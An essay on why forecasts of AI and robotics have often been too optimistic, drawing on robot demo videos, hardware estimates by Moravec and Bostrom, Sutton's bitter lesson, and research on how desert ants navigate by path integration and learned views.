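- Is the robot acting by itself, repeating a fixed sequence of movements, or following a human operator? Deepam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advised in Digital Today's *Experts warn flashy humanoid robot stunt videos should be viewed with suspicion* that viewers should be very suspicious unless the maker states that the robot is fully autonomous.
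- Has anyone cut the footage or speeded it up, and does a cable hold the robot up or supply its power? Payne, in *Hizook on video ethics in robotics research*, drew attention to proposals that makers should disclose such things.
- How many attempts did the robot make, and how many succeeded?
- Has it practised with these objects in this room, and what would happen if someone moved them?

Newman also suggests asking which difficulties the scene leaves out. A robot that folds a shirt already lying flat on an empty table has not shown that it can find the shirt in a laundry basket.

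Live events are harder to edit than videos. In October 2026 the Chinese company Unitree released a video of its new H2-X humanoid jumping from a platform about four metres high and doing a flip. The next day, at a conference in Hangzhou, the robot failed a side flip and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Neither the video nor the failed flip shows how often the robot falls.

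### Funding and deadlines

Researchers usually need money before they have results, and predicting early success helps them get it. The forecasts of funded projects can therefore be too optimistic even if everyone is honest. Suppose five groups estimate that a problem will take 8, 12, 15, 20 and 30 years, and a funder chooses the group with the shortest estimate. If the middle estimate is right, the project will overrun by seven years.

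Rivalry between countries added to this pressure in the 1980s. Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to help Japanese firms lead the computer industry instead of following IBM. Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped found companies that sold expert systems, co-wrote a 1983 book urging the United States to respond. The US defence research agency then used the Japanese challenge to win support for its Strategic Computing Initiative. American officials had little reason to question Japan's forecasts, which were among their best arguments for more money.

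The agency also promised military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. These promises made the programme easier to explain to Congress, but tied research to a timetable for machines that nobody yet knew how to build. In 1985 the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace, and the agency ended the project a few years later. Japan's project finished in 1992 after spending about $400 million. It produced working parallel computers, but not the machines that could converse and reason like people.

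Executives who forecast a boom in humanoid robots today also stand to gain from it. In 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan for Elon Musk worth up to about $1 trillion. The payout depends partly on the company's market value and partly on other targets, including the delivery of a million robots. In July 2024 Musk said Tesla would have "genuinely useful" humanoids working in its own operations in 2025, and in March 2025 he hoped to build about 5,000 that year. In January 2026 he told investors that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, was still in research and development and not doing significant work in the company's factories.

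Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to many robot makers, so it can profit whichever of them succeeds. In January 2025 Huang said that the "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was "just around the corner", and a year later he said it had arrived. But in September 2026 Newman could still find no robot equivalent of ChatGPT. Huang also predicted in March 2025 that factories would be using humanoids widely in less than five years, a deadline that has not yet passed.

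### In defence of optimism

People might never start some worthwhile projects if they knew how hard the work would be. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that planners who underestimate a project's difficulties also underestimate their own ability to solve them. Bent Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein tested this idea on about 2,000 projects in 2016 and found that it was usually wrong, because most projects had cost overruns that outweighed any unexpected benefits. But a few very large successes may matter more in research than in building roads or dams.

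Rosenblatt expected that the perceptron's successors would read handwriting, respond to speech and translate between spoken languages. Larger neural networks now do all three, but this took far longer than he predicted. Even in his attack on AI research, McDermott wrote that exploring weird ideas was "the only way to make progress", and he ended by saying that most AI workers were responsible people and that other fields would probably turn out to have "equally bad faults".

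Critics can have incentives too. Minsky and Papert, whose book damaged the reputation of neural networks, led a laboratory that worked on the rival symbolic approach. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that the official verdict was to abandon neural networks because symbolic AI had become the established approach, with its own system for allocating money. Researchers revised that history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Minsky and Papert's mathematics was sound, but it did not justify giving up on larger networks.

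### The AI effect

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* describes how people often call new software AI, then treat it as an ordinary application once the novelty wears off. The computer scientist Martha Pollack called this "a crazy position to be in". Navigation programs, for example, use search methods descended from ones that AI researchers published in the 1960s, but few drivers think of these programs as AI.

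The effect makes progress look slower than it is. If people cross each solved problem off the list of things that need intelligence, the list will only contain things machines cannot do. But sometimes people have good reason to change their minds. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to suspect that a program would need broad intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue won without it, which showed that chess at that level does not require it.

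Forecasters can limit this problem by describing the task and the standard of success in advance, as Turing did in 1950. When a language model met his standard in 2025, people could still argue about whether it was intelligent, but not about whether it had met the standard.

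## Whether the computers were too weak

Slow computers are a simpler explanation for AI's slow progress than misleading names or misjudged difficulty. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs tend to improve at the rate that researchers get faster hardware. If he was right, some old ideas should have begun to work once computers became fast enough.

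### Moravec's estimate from the retina

A brain does not execute instructions, so nobody can look up its speed. Moravec started with a part of the nervous system whose work engineers already knew how to program. The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement and passes the results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. He reasoned as follows:

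1. Each fibre carries the signal for one small patch of the image, so the retina makes about a million detections per image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, or 100 million for the whole image.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which would take a computer a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
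4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate assumes that a very efficient program can reproduce what a thousand neurons do together without imitating each one.

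The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that the whole brain does as much work per cubic centimetre as the retina and that people could program the rest of it equally efficiently. Engineers in 1998 knew how to detect edges but not how a brain plans a meal. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998), a philosopher, counted signals instead. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections between neurons) each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and arrived at about 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. He regarded this as close to an upper limit, because many neurons seem to duplicate each other's work. Moravec's own estimate had risen tenfold since *Mind Children*, where he put the brain at 10 trillion operations a second.

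Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Ordinary chess programs needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, and a result of one three-hundredth would also have been hard to dismiss as implausible.

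### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec's history of AI hardware is better evidence than his estimate of the brain's computing power. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) because laboratories had been buying cheaper and cheaper machines. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* gives typical prices of $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. The lower prices let many more researchers have a computer, though hardly anyone got a faster one. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years programs learned to transcribe continuous speech from almost any English speaker, and experimental vans steered themselves across the United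 States.

He also listed the computing power that different visual tasks had needed. A robot could track a white line with 1 MIPS and follow a road with 100. Finding objects in a cluttered bin seemed to need about 10,000, because programs running at 10 MIPS took about an hour. This helps explain why the robots of the early 1970s needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Some reasoning programs were also short of power. The program that proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so it would have taken nearly five years on a typical AI computer of the 1970s.

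Chess is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Computer companies wanted publicity, so from 1960 on they lent chess programmers some of their largest machines. Chess programs kept improving through both AI winters, while most other AI research had neither such machines nor such steady progress. The comparison is imperfect because chess also has exact rules and an agreed scale of playing strength.

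A stricter test is whether human-level AI arrived along with the hardware. Bostrom forecast that the best supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure for the brain, 10¹⁴ operations a second, between 2004 and 2008, and his own figure, 10¹⁷, between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the first figure by 2005, and IBM's Summit passed the second in 2018. But in a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He had never expected hardware to be enough, and he had guessed that neuroscientists would need until about 2012 to learn the brain's basic principles.

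Researchers rarely had a supercomputer to themselves, so a delay of some years does not refute the hardware explanation. Graphics chips shortened that delay. In 2009 about $500 bought a card that could perform about two trillion operations a second, according to the Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* (2009). Fifty of them, for about $25,000, would have matched Moravec's estimate for the brain. The same post noted that nobody yet had working algorithms for general intelligence.

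### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that the most effective methods in the long run are general ones that can use more and more computing power. He named two, search and learning.

Sutton described a pattern that he thought had repeated for decades. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from a rival method that contains less human knowledge and uses much more computation. He found the lesson bitter because it means much of the researchers' careful work was wasted. Researchers can easily make this mistake because computers improve only a little during a typical research project but enormously over a career.

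His examples included chess and Go, where programs that relied on search, and later on self-play, beat programs that relied more on human understanding of the game. Speech recognition programs of the 1970s used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but lost to statistical methods that did far more calculation. Deep learning later used even less of this knowledge and even more calculation. In vision, researchers had designed programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but deep networks that learned what to look for did much better.

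The history of neural networks supports Sutton, because an old design became much more powerful at a larger scale. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network with fewer than 10,000 adjustable values to read handwritten digits. It learned from about 7,300 images over three days on a workstation. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 had the same basic design. In both, each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and many units share connection strengths. But the 2012 network had 60 million adjustable values and learned from 1.2 million photographs, in about six days on two graphics cards.

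Even among those who blamed AI's slow progress on weak computers, few expected backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, to scale as far as it has. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that it worked for up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. Researchers now use it to train language models with hundreds of billions of adjustable values.

Better methods also contributed. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network and applied training techniques developed since then. He could not get the original images, so he used the same number of handwritten digits from a later collection. He kept the network about the same size, and the number of errors fell by about 60 per cent. A laboratory in 1989 could therefore have done noticeably better with later ideas. It still could not have built the 2012 network, because it had neither the computing power nor a million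 labelled photographs.

Sutton's argument allows for some human design. He acknowledged that modern vision networks have a few assumptions built in, such as that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. His examples are also all successes, and he did not count the projects that used a lot of computation and failed. More importantly, extra computing power only makes a program more skilled if the program has something to search or learn from. A chess program can generate millions of games from the rules, and a language model can use text that people have already written. There is no comparable store of recordings of what a hand feels and does while washing dishes.

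### Claims that machines had reached insect level

If weak computers had held AI back, a computer as powerful as an insect's brain might be expected to behave like an insect. Several writers have suggested that such computers did. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that laboratory computers were "roughly equal in power to the nervous systems of insects", and that the best machines had minds more like those of insects than of humans. Kirkus Reviews opened its review with the book's forecast that robots with human intelligence would be "common within fifty years", or by 2038.

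That deadline has not passed, but an earlier one has. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article in Scientific American, Moravec expected that by 2010 there would be human-sized robots with abilities similar to a lizard's. They would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. The robot vacuum cleaners sold in 2010 were small discs that did nothing else. Grace (2015) notes that by 2009 Moravec thought computers would take another 20 to 30 years to close the gap with the brain, apparently because prices were no longer falling as quickly.

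Bostrom was the most explicit, writing that the computers of the 1970s had power "comparable to that of insects" and had "achieved approximately insect-level intelligence". Moravec's own conversion, 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, contradicts the claim about power. Moravec gave a housefly 100,000 neurons and rated a 100-MIPS robot as its equal. A typical AI computer of the 1970s ran at about 1 MIPS, a hundredth of the fly's power. An ant, with 250,000 neurons, would need 250 MIPS. Bostrom gave no evidence for the claim about intelligence.

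In 2021 two people disagreed in the comments on Kokotajlo's forecasting essay *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) over how seriously to take such remarks. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, recalled an argument he had often heard a few years earlier. AI had supposedly reached insect-level intelligence at about the same time as insect-level computing power, so it should reach human-level intelligence at about the time it reached human-level computing power. Garfinkel was suspicious because Moravec and Bostrom had already believed that machines had insect-level intelligence decades before, when computers were far weaker.

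The other commenter guessed that Bostrom's remark was just a quip, and that "insect-level" meant the programs were "pretty dumb". Bostrom had moved straight on to another subject, and his main point, that the old computers had been too small, looked very accurate in hindsight. The commenter also suggested that Moravec may have been thinking of particular behaviours, such as following scent trails or flying towards lights, and may have overlooked how well insects control their bodies.

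Garfinkel admitted that he was not sure how seriously Bostrom had meant it. He did not think Moravec was joking, though he agreed that the comparison in *Mind Children* was brief and not rigorous. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots as a step towards human-level ones, clearly meant his comparisons seriously. Garfinkel's warning holds however seriously Bostrom meant his. People who expect to find insect-level intelligence can easily find it if they rely on impressions, do not define the term, and look mainly at what machines can already do.

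### A comparison with bees

The same year, Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, posted a more careful comparison, *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, under the username guicost. It compared how well bees and a neural network recognise types of image after seeing very few examples.

The data on bees came from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee flew into a maze and saw a sample picture, such as a landscape or a star-shaped flower. Further on, it saw four pictures, each with a tube beside it, and only the tube by the matching picture led to sugar solution. Over three days each bee collected about 80 rewards for choosing a picture identical to the sample. The researchers then tested the bees with new pictures. None was identical to the sample, but one was of the same type. The bees chose the picture of the same type about 60 per cent of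 the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, although nobody had trained them to match types.

Shor chose a network by Lee and colleagues (2019) that was right 72.8 per cent of the time when it had to choose between five types after one example of each. Choosing between five types is harder than choosing between four, and Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55 per cent on such a test. The bees may have done worse partly because they could hardly see the pictures. From where they made their choice, each picture covered only about 20 by 20 of the points a bee's eye can distinguish.

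The two differed much more in computation. The network needed about 20 million operations to classify an image. For the bee, Shor started from a million neurons and a billion synapses, assumed that about a third of the brain was involved, and guessed that a choice took five seconds. This gave 20 billion operations, a thousand times as many as the network needed.

Shor listed several reasons why this comparison is unfair to bees. A bee's brain also controls flight and much else, while the network does only one thing. The bees learned to match types without being trained to do so, whereas Lee's team designed and trained the network for this kind of test. The estimate of the bee's computation could also be wrong by a factor of a hundred. One reader thought a fair comparison would cut the network's advantage from a factor of a thousand to about twenty. Others pointed out that the calculation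 omitted the computation used to train the network, which is usually most of the total.

The comparison is still useful evidence that a network can match or beat an insect at one skill, recognising small pictures, without needing more computation than the insect's brain performs. The commenter who had defended Bostrom thought that the bees' score was not very impressive, so someone could have written much the same post in the 1990s and concluded that computer vision was at bee level. So a machine may match a bee at classifying pictures long before it can do anything else that a bee does.

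### How much computation does an ant's brain perform?

Counting signals gives a simple estimate for an ant:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

The best data on an insect's synapses come from the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome, or full wiring map, of an adult fly's brain. It contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, roughly 360 per neuron. Ants are more closely related to bees than to flies, and Shor's round estimates for the bee work out to 1,000 synapses per neuron.

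The other two numbers are much less certain. Shor took them from a study of the human brain by Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith estimated that a synapse carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average, and that imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 operations. Bostrom assumed 100 signals a second. The low estimate below uses 1 signal a second, and the high estimate uses 100.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
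| Neurons | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Synapses per neuron | 360 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Signals per synapse per second | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Operations per second | 90 million | 15 billion | 2.5 trillion |

Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions per neuron gives 250 million, near the low end of this wide range. Current chips are well above the range. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in 2025, has a peak speed of about 2,000 trillion operations a second. Chips reach such speeds only with very low-precision numbers and ideal programs, but even at a hundredth of its peak, the Thor would perform 20 trillion operations a second, eight times the high estimate. The Thor also has enough memory. An ant with 1,000 synapses per neuron has 250 million synapses, which would take up 250 megabytes at one byte each, and the Thor has 128 gigabytes.

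Simulating an ant's brain in much more detail would take more computing power. Bostrom mentions Blue Brain, a project to model the chemistry and electrical activity of individual neurons in the outer layer of the brain, which planned to use 22.8 trillion operations a second for 10,000 neurons. At that rate, an ant's brain would take 570 trillion operations a second, which would probably require several data-centre chips at the necessary precision. But a robot doesn't have to reproduce the chemistry of an ant's neurons to behave like an ant.

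By the low estimate, an ordinary personal computer had enough computing power to match an ant's brain by about 1997. By the high estimate, two graphics cards costing about $1,000 in total had enough in 2009. An ant's brain is still far more energy-efficient, running on a tiny fraction of a watt, while the Thor can draw up to 130 watts. This matters for an ant-sized robot but not for a dog-sized one, which can carry a large battery.

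### Enough power without the behaviour

Weak hardware explains much of AI's difficulty in the 1970s, when an AI program typically had less than a hundredth of the computing power that an ant needs by Moravec's conversion. It is a poor explanation for why robots today lack an ant's range of behaviour. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that rising computing power would gradually flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement and hand-eye coordination among the highest peaks, which would flood last. That may be right for human hands, but an ant walks over gravel and carries awkward objects with a brain that is worth 250 MIPS by his own conversion.

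Bostrom's argument also has a gap. He wrote that the cause of AI's past failure would be gone once human-equivalent hardware arrived. But removing one cause does not help much if others remain, and researchers could not tell how many others there were while computers were too weak for any program to succeed.

A defender of the hardware explanation can reply that running a program takes much less computation than finding it. An ant is born with most of its abilities because evolution has been testing variations of the insect brain for hundreds of millions of years. About 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time. At the middle estimate, their brains together perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations every second, about as many as outside researchers think it took to train the largest language models of 2025, so nobody could repeat evolution's search by brute force.

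This reply is partly right, and it fits Sutton's view that computing power matters most for search and learning. But engineers have advantages over evolution, because they can change a design deliberately and aim for a particular skill. Moravec also pointed out that a large computer at a factory can do the training once and copy the result into any number of cheaper robots. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a program for ant-like behaviour, so computers may still be too weak to train one even though they are powerful enough to run it.

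Copying a real brain would avoid the search, but it takes more than a wiring map. Biologists published a nearly complete map of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, and by Moravec's rate, simulating them would take less computing power than a 1970s computer had. In 2024, a detailed simulation reproduced the worm's zigzag crawl towards food but not its whole range of behaviour. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or how the chemicals that spread between neurons change their activity.

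Researchers have got further with the fly. Also in 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used its connectome to build a simplified model of the whole brain that runs on a laptop. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model could not learn and did not include a body.

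## What an ant can do and how it does it

Engineers would have little need to copy an insect's brain if a few simple rules produced its behaviour. Herbert Simon argued that simple rules could do so in his 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, in which he imagined an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe, but the ant may only be heading home and going round obstacles as it meets them. Simon concluded that the path's complexity is really "complexity in the surface of the beach, not the complexity in the ant". He then made the same argument about people.

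The biologist Antoine Wystrach, who studies how ants navigate, discussed this passage in an essay for The Conversation. He thinks it gave researchers a good method, which is to assume that an animal is as simple as possible and add an ability only when the simpler explanation fails. But decades of such research have moved researchers away from Simon's conclusion. Ants find their way by the sun, polarised light, remembered scenery, smells, wind, slope, the texture of the ground and their own steps. Wystrach believes Simon would be surprised at how complex ants are.

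Desert ants are a good test of Simon's idea because some of them live on salt pans, where the ground is flat and almost featureless. An ant looking for dead insects there takes a winding path, although there are no obstacles to avoid. When it finds food, it walks almost straight back to a nest entrance it cannot see. The terrain explains neither path. The return path looks simpler, but the ant can take it only if it has kept track of its turns on the way out.

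### Path integration

Path integration means keeping track of the direction and distance home by adding up each stretch of one's own movement. Much of the research has been on *Cataglyphis*, a group of desert ants whose foraging trips can be up to 1,200 metres long, according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*. The ant needs to know the direction and length of every stretch.

An ant judges direction mainly from the sky. Sunlight vibrates in every direction at right angles to its path, but light that the air has scattered vibrates mostly in one direction, which makes it polarised. At each point in a blue sky, this direction is at right angles to a line drawn from that point to the sun. An animal that can detect polarisation can work out where the sun is from a patch of sky, even if a hill or a cloud hides the sun. Cells along the upper rim of an ant's eye respond most strongly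 to light that vibrates in a particular direction. Experimenters can turn a walking ant off course by holding a polarising filter over it. The sun moves during the day, and ants correct for this with an internal clock.

The ant then has to combine its directions and distances. If it walks a distance s₁ in direction θ₁, then s₂ in direction θ₂, and so on, with directions measured clockwise from north, its position relative to the nest is

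x = s₁ sin θ₁ + s₂ sin θ₂ + … (metres east)

y = s₁ cos θ₁ + s₂ cos θ₂ + … (metres north)

The home vector is the arrow from the ant back to the nest. Its length is √(x² + y²), where x and y are the ant's net distances east and north of the nest. If an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, the nest is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away, in a direction 37 degrees west of due south. The ant does not have to remember its route, only the running totals x and y, because a thousand short zigzags that add up to the same totals give the same home vector.

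These equations describe what the ant achieves, but its brain need not calculate sines and cosines as a computer would. Experiments show that the ant relies on a stored vector. If a researcher picks up an ant that has just found food and puts it down somewhere else, it walks in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the food. It then starts searching for the nest there, although the nest is elsewhere.

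### Ants on stilts

How ants measure distance was an open question for a century. Ants carrying heavy loads judge distance as well as unladen ones, which is evidence that they don't measure it by the energy they use. Honeybees use optic flow, the movement of the scenery across the eye, but desert ants can judge distance in complete darkness, so they must have another method. In 1904 the psychologist Henri Piéron suggested that they count their steps.

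Wittlinger (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, tested this suggestion with Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf in Tunisia. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a straight channel from the nest to a feeder. When the ants arrived, the researchers lengthened the legs of some by gluing on pig bristles, and shortened the legs of others by cutting them halfway along one segment. They then gave each ant a piece of food and moved the ant to a second, parallel channel with no nest. An ant that thinks it has reached home makes a U-turn and paces back and forth, so the researchers could see how far it expected to walk.

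| Legs | Length of stride | Distance walked when altered at the feeder | Distance walked on a later trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| On stilts | 14.8 mm | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 13.0 mm | 10.20 m | not retested |
| Shortened | 8.6 mm | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Each distance is the median for 25 ants. The results in the last column are the most convincing. The researchers returned the altered ants to the nest and tested them again when they next appeared at the feeder. The ants had now made the outward journey on their new legs as well, and they judged the distance correctly. Stilts therefore caused an error only when an ant's stride changed length between the journey out and the journey back, and did not damage its ability to measure distance.

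The results also rule out timing as the way the ants measure distance. Ants on stilts walked slightly more slowly than normal ants, at 0.29 metres a second instead of 0.31. If they had walked for as long as the outward trip took, they would have stopped after about 9.4 metres instead of 15.

The size of the overshoot was harder to explain. A normal ant takes about 785 strides to cover 10.2 metres. On stilts, the same number of strides would cover only 11.6 metres, but the ants walked 15.3. Faster ants take longer strides, so Wittlinger raised the prediction to 14.25 metres by assuming that the ants on stilts had run much faster than normal, but the speeds he had measured do not support this. A follow-up study the next year compared strides at equal stepping rates and found that the predictions matched the distances. Some signal in the ants' nervous system probably grows with each step, though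 nobody thinks they literally count.

Later work suggests that desert ants do not rely on step counting alone. A plain step counter would overestimate the distance home for an ant that had climbed over several hills, but *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* notes that path integration remains accurate on such journeys, so the ant must somehow allow for the slope. *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes a second distance gauge, which does use optic flow. This gauge is useful when one ant carries another, because the carried ant takes no steps.

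### Errors and how ants recover from them

Small errors in the direction of each stride need not take an ant far off course. An ant takes about 3,800 strides to walk 50 metres. If each stride were off by about 10 degrees, as often to the left as to the right, the errors would mostly cancel out, and the ant would typically end up only about 14 centimetres to one side of its intended path.

An error that is always in the same direction is much worse. An ant 50 metres from the nest will miss it by 50 × sin 2°, or about 1.7 metres, if its compass was accurate on the way out but is off by 2 degrees on the way home. From 200 metres, it would miss by about 7 metres. If the compass were 2 degrees off on both journeys, the ant would still get home, just as ants that had worn stilts in both directions stopped at the right place. But the error can differ between journeys, because the sun moves, clouds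 cover different parts of the sky, and loose sand can shorten a stride. An ant using path integration alone cannot detect such errors, which accumulate until it gets home and can start again from zero.

A miss of 1.7 metres is serious for an animal about a centimetre long, especially when the nest entrance is an inconspicuous hole. An ant that reaches the end of its home vector without finding the nest begins a systematic search. It walks in widening loops and keeps returning to the point where the search began. It therefore searches most thoroughly around its best estimate of the nest's position, where the nest is most likely to be.

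Ants also navigate by remembered views, which do not become less accurate with distance. Some species learn visual routes that wind through vegetation for up to a hundred metres, Wystrach explained in *A better understanding of the sophistication behind ant navigation*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. He exaggerated when he added that these ants "never get lost", because his own essay describes what ants do when they are lost.

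An ant's recent experience changes how it uses its compass. In experiments by Wystrach and his colleagues, ants that suddenly found themselves in unfamiliar surroundings headed back the way they had come, but only if they had just seen the area around their nest. This makes sense because an ant that has just seen the nest area and no longer recognises anything has probably gone past the nest, while one that has not seen it may not have got there yet.

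Wystrach concludes that ants have separate but interacting systems for path integration, familiar scenery, searching and backtracking, rather than a single map that combines all this information. Some researchers disagree and argue that insects do have a simple map, though the behaviour described here does not require one. Either way, when one system fails, the ant has another to fall back on.

### Learning walks

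An ant cannot use views of the nest's surroundings until it has learned them. Before they start foraging, desert ants make a series of short trips around the nest, called learning walks. On these walks, they often stop or turn on the spot to look around. According to the summary in *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot* (Misiek, Philippides and colleagues, 2026), ants walk faster, go further from the nest, take straighter paths and stop less often to look around as they gain experience.

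Pauline Fleischmann and colleagues tested whether ants learn from this. They placed three black cylinders, each 38 centimetres high, two metres from a nest on a bare Tunisian salt pan and followed individually marked ants from their first walks. At different stages, they caught ants close to the nest, where the home vector is almost zero. They took each ant to a distant field with an identical set of cylinders, released it three metres from where the nest would have been, and recorded its path for five minutes. Ants with more experience searched closer to that spot. Since path integration could not have guided them, they must have remembered the view.

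Experienced foragers begin making learning walks again when researchers change the scenery around the nest, so the walks are not just a fixed stage in an ant's development. Researchers are less sure how an ant decides that it needs to look around. Misiek and colleagues propose that it compares two estimates of the nest's direction, one from path integration and one from remembered views. If they differ, the ant slows down, turns more and goes home early. As it learns, the estimates converge and its walks become longer and straighter. A competing model by Xiang and colleagues uses only how familiar the current view is. Each model reproduces several features of real walks, so the ants' behaviour alone does not show which is right.

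### What happens in the ant's brain

Two brain regions are important to these abilities. The mushroom body stores learned associations, including remembered views. The central complex tracks which way the insect is facing and helps it steer. Biologists know what these regions look like and have some direct evidence of what they do, but detailed explanations of how they guide an ant home are still models.

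The best evidence of what the mushroom body does comes from switching it off. In 2020 Cornelia Buehlmann and colleagues trained wood ants to walk in a particular direction relative to a visual landmark, then injected a local anaesthetic into their mushroom bodies. The ants no longer walked in the direction they had learned. They could still see and walk, and they still headed for a large dark shape, which wood ants do without training. This shows that ants need the mushroom body to use learned views, but not how the mushroom body stores them.

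The usual model works as follows:

1. Each view activates a small fraction of the mushroom body's many thousands of neurons. Different views activate different combinations.
2. When the ant learns a view, the connections from the active neurons to an output neuron become weaker.
3. If the ant later sees the same view, the same neurons become active, but their weakened connections produce only a small output. An unfamiliar view produces a large one.
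4. The ant turns from side to side and walks in the direction in which the output is lowest.

An ant that worked like this would only need to tell whether the scene ahead was familiar. It would not need to know where it was or recognise any object. Part of Simon's idea still holds in this model, because much of the information that guides the ant is in the scenery.

Some of the best evidence about the central complex comes from other insects. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded activity in the brains of fruit flies walking on a ball. They found a ring of neurons with a single active patch, which moved round the ring as the fly turned, like a compass needle. Two years later, Thomas Stone and colleagues recorded neurons in the central complex of a tropical bee that respond to direction and speed of travel, and proposed a circuit that could use these signals for path integration.

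In this kind of circuit, each of several groups of neurons has a preferred direction and adds up how far the insect has gone that way. After the ant in the earlier example walks 30 metres east and 40 metres north, the group for north holds 40, the group for east holds 30, and the group for north-east holds about 49.5. The groups for south and west hold −40 and −30, which real neurons could represent as activity below their normal level. The peak of this pattern gives the insect's direction from the nest, and the height of the peak gives the distance. To get home, the insect turns until it faces the opposite direction.

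Researchers have measured the compass and speed signals, but the running total is part of the model. Nobody has recorded a home vector building up in the brain of an ant foraging outdoors, which would require attaching electrodes to an animal that weighs about ten milligrams. Wystrach's team instead tests its models by placing ants on floating balls inside a cylinder of lights showing an artificial landscape. The researchers then give a simulated ant the same experience and compare their behavior. Wystrach told CORDIS that real ants were still "far better navigators than our models".

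### Ants and people solve the same puzzle

A desert ant forages alone, and only about 1 per cent of some 15,000 ant species work together to carry heavy loads, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024). One of them is the longhorn crazy ant, which is about three millimetres long and named for its erratic dashing. Ofer Feinerman, a physicist at the institute, became interested in these ants when he saw them carrying off his colleagues' cat food.

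In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave ants and people the same puzzle, which was to move a T-shaped object through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The object fits through only if turned and moved in a particular order, and most of the obvious moves lead to a dead end. The puzzle came in several sizes with the same proportions. The ants took part because the object smelled of food and the exit led towards their nest.

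The people held the object by handles that measured how hard each person pulled. Some groups could talk freely, while others had to stay silent and wear masks and sunglasses so that they could communicate only by pulling, as the ants mostly did. *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, by the blogger Marco Giancotti, gives approximate success rates from the study.

| Solvers | Number in group | Success |
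|---|---|---|
| Ants | 1 | Very few ever succeeded |
| Ants | About 7 | About half succeeded eventually |
| Ants | About 80 | All succeeded eventually |
| People | 1 | 60 per cent in fewer than 13 attempts |
| People, silent | 6 to 9, or 26 | 17 per cent in fewer than 13 attempts |
| People, talking | 6 to 9, or 26 | 75 per cent in fewer than 13 attempts |

On average, people did better than ants, and only the best groups of ants outperformed the worst groups of people. The 100 per cent for large groups of ants does not contradict this, because the figures for ants and people measure different things. Ants did much better in large groups, but people who could not talk did worse together than alone. These groups of people tended to agree quickly on the most obvious move, which in this puzzle was usually wrong.

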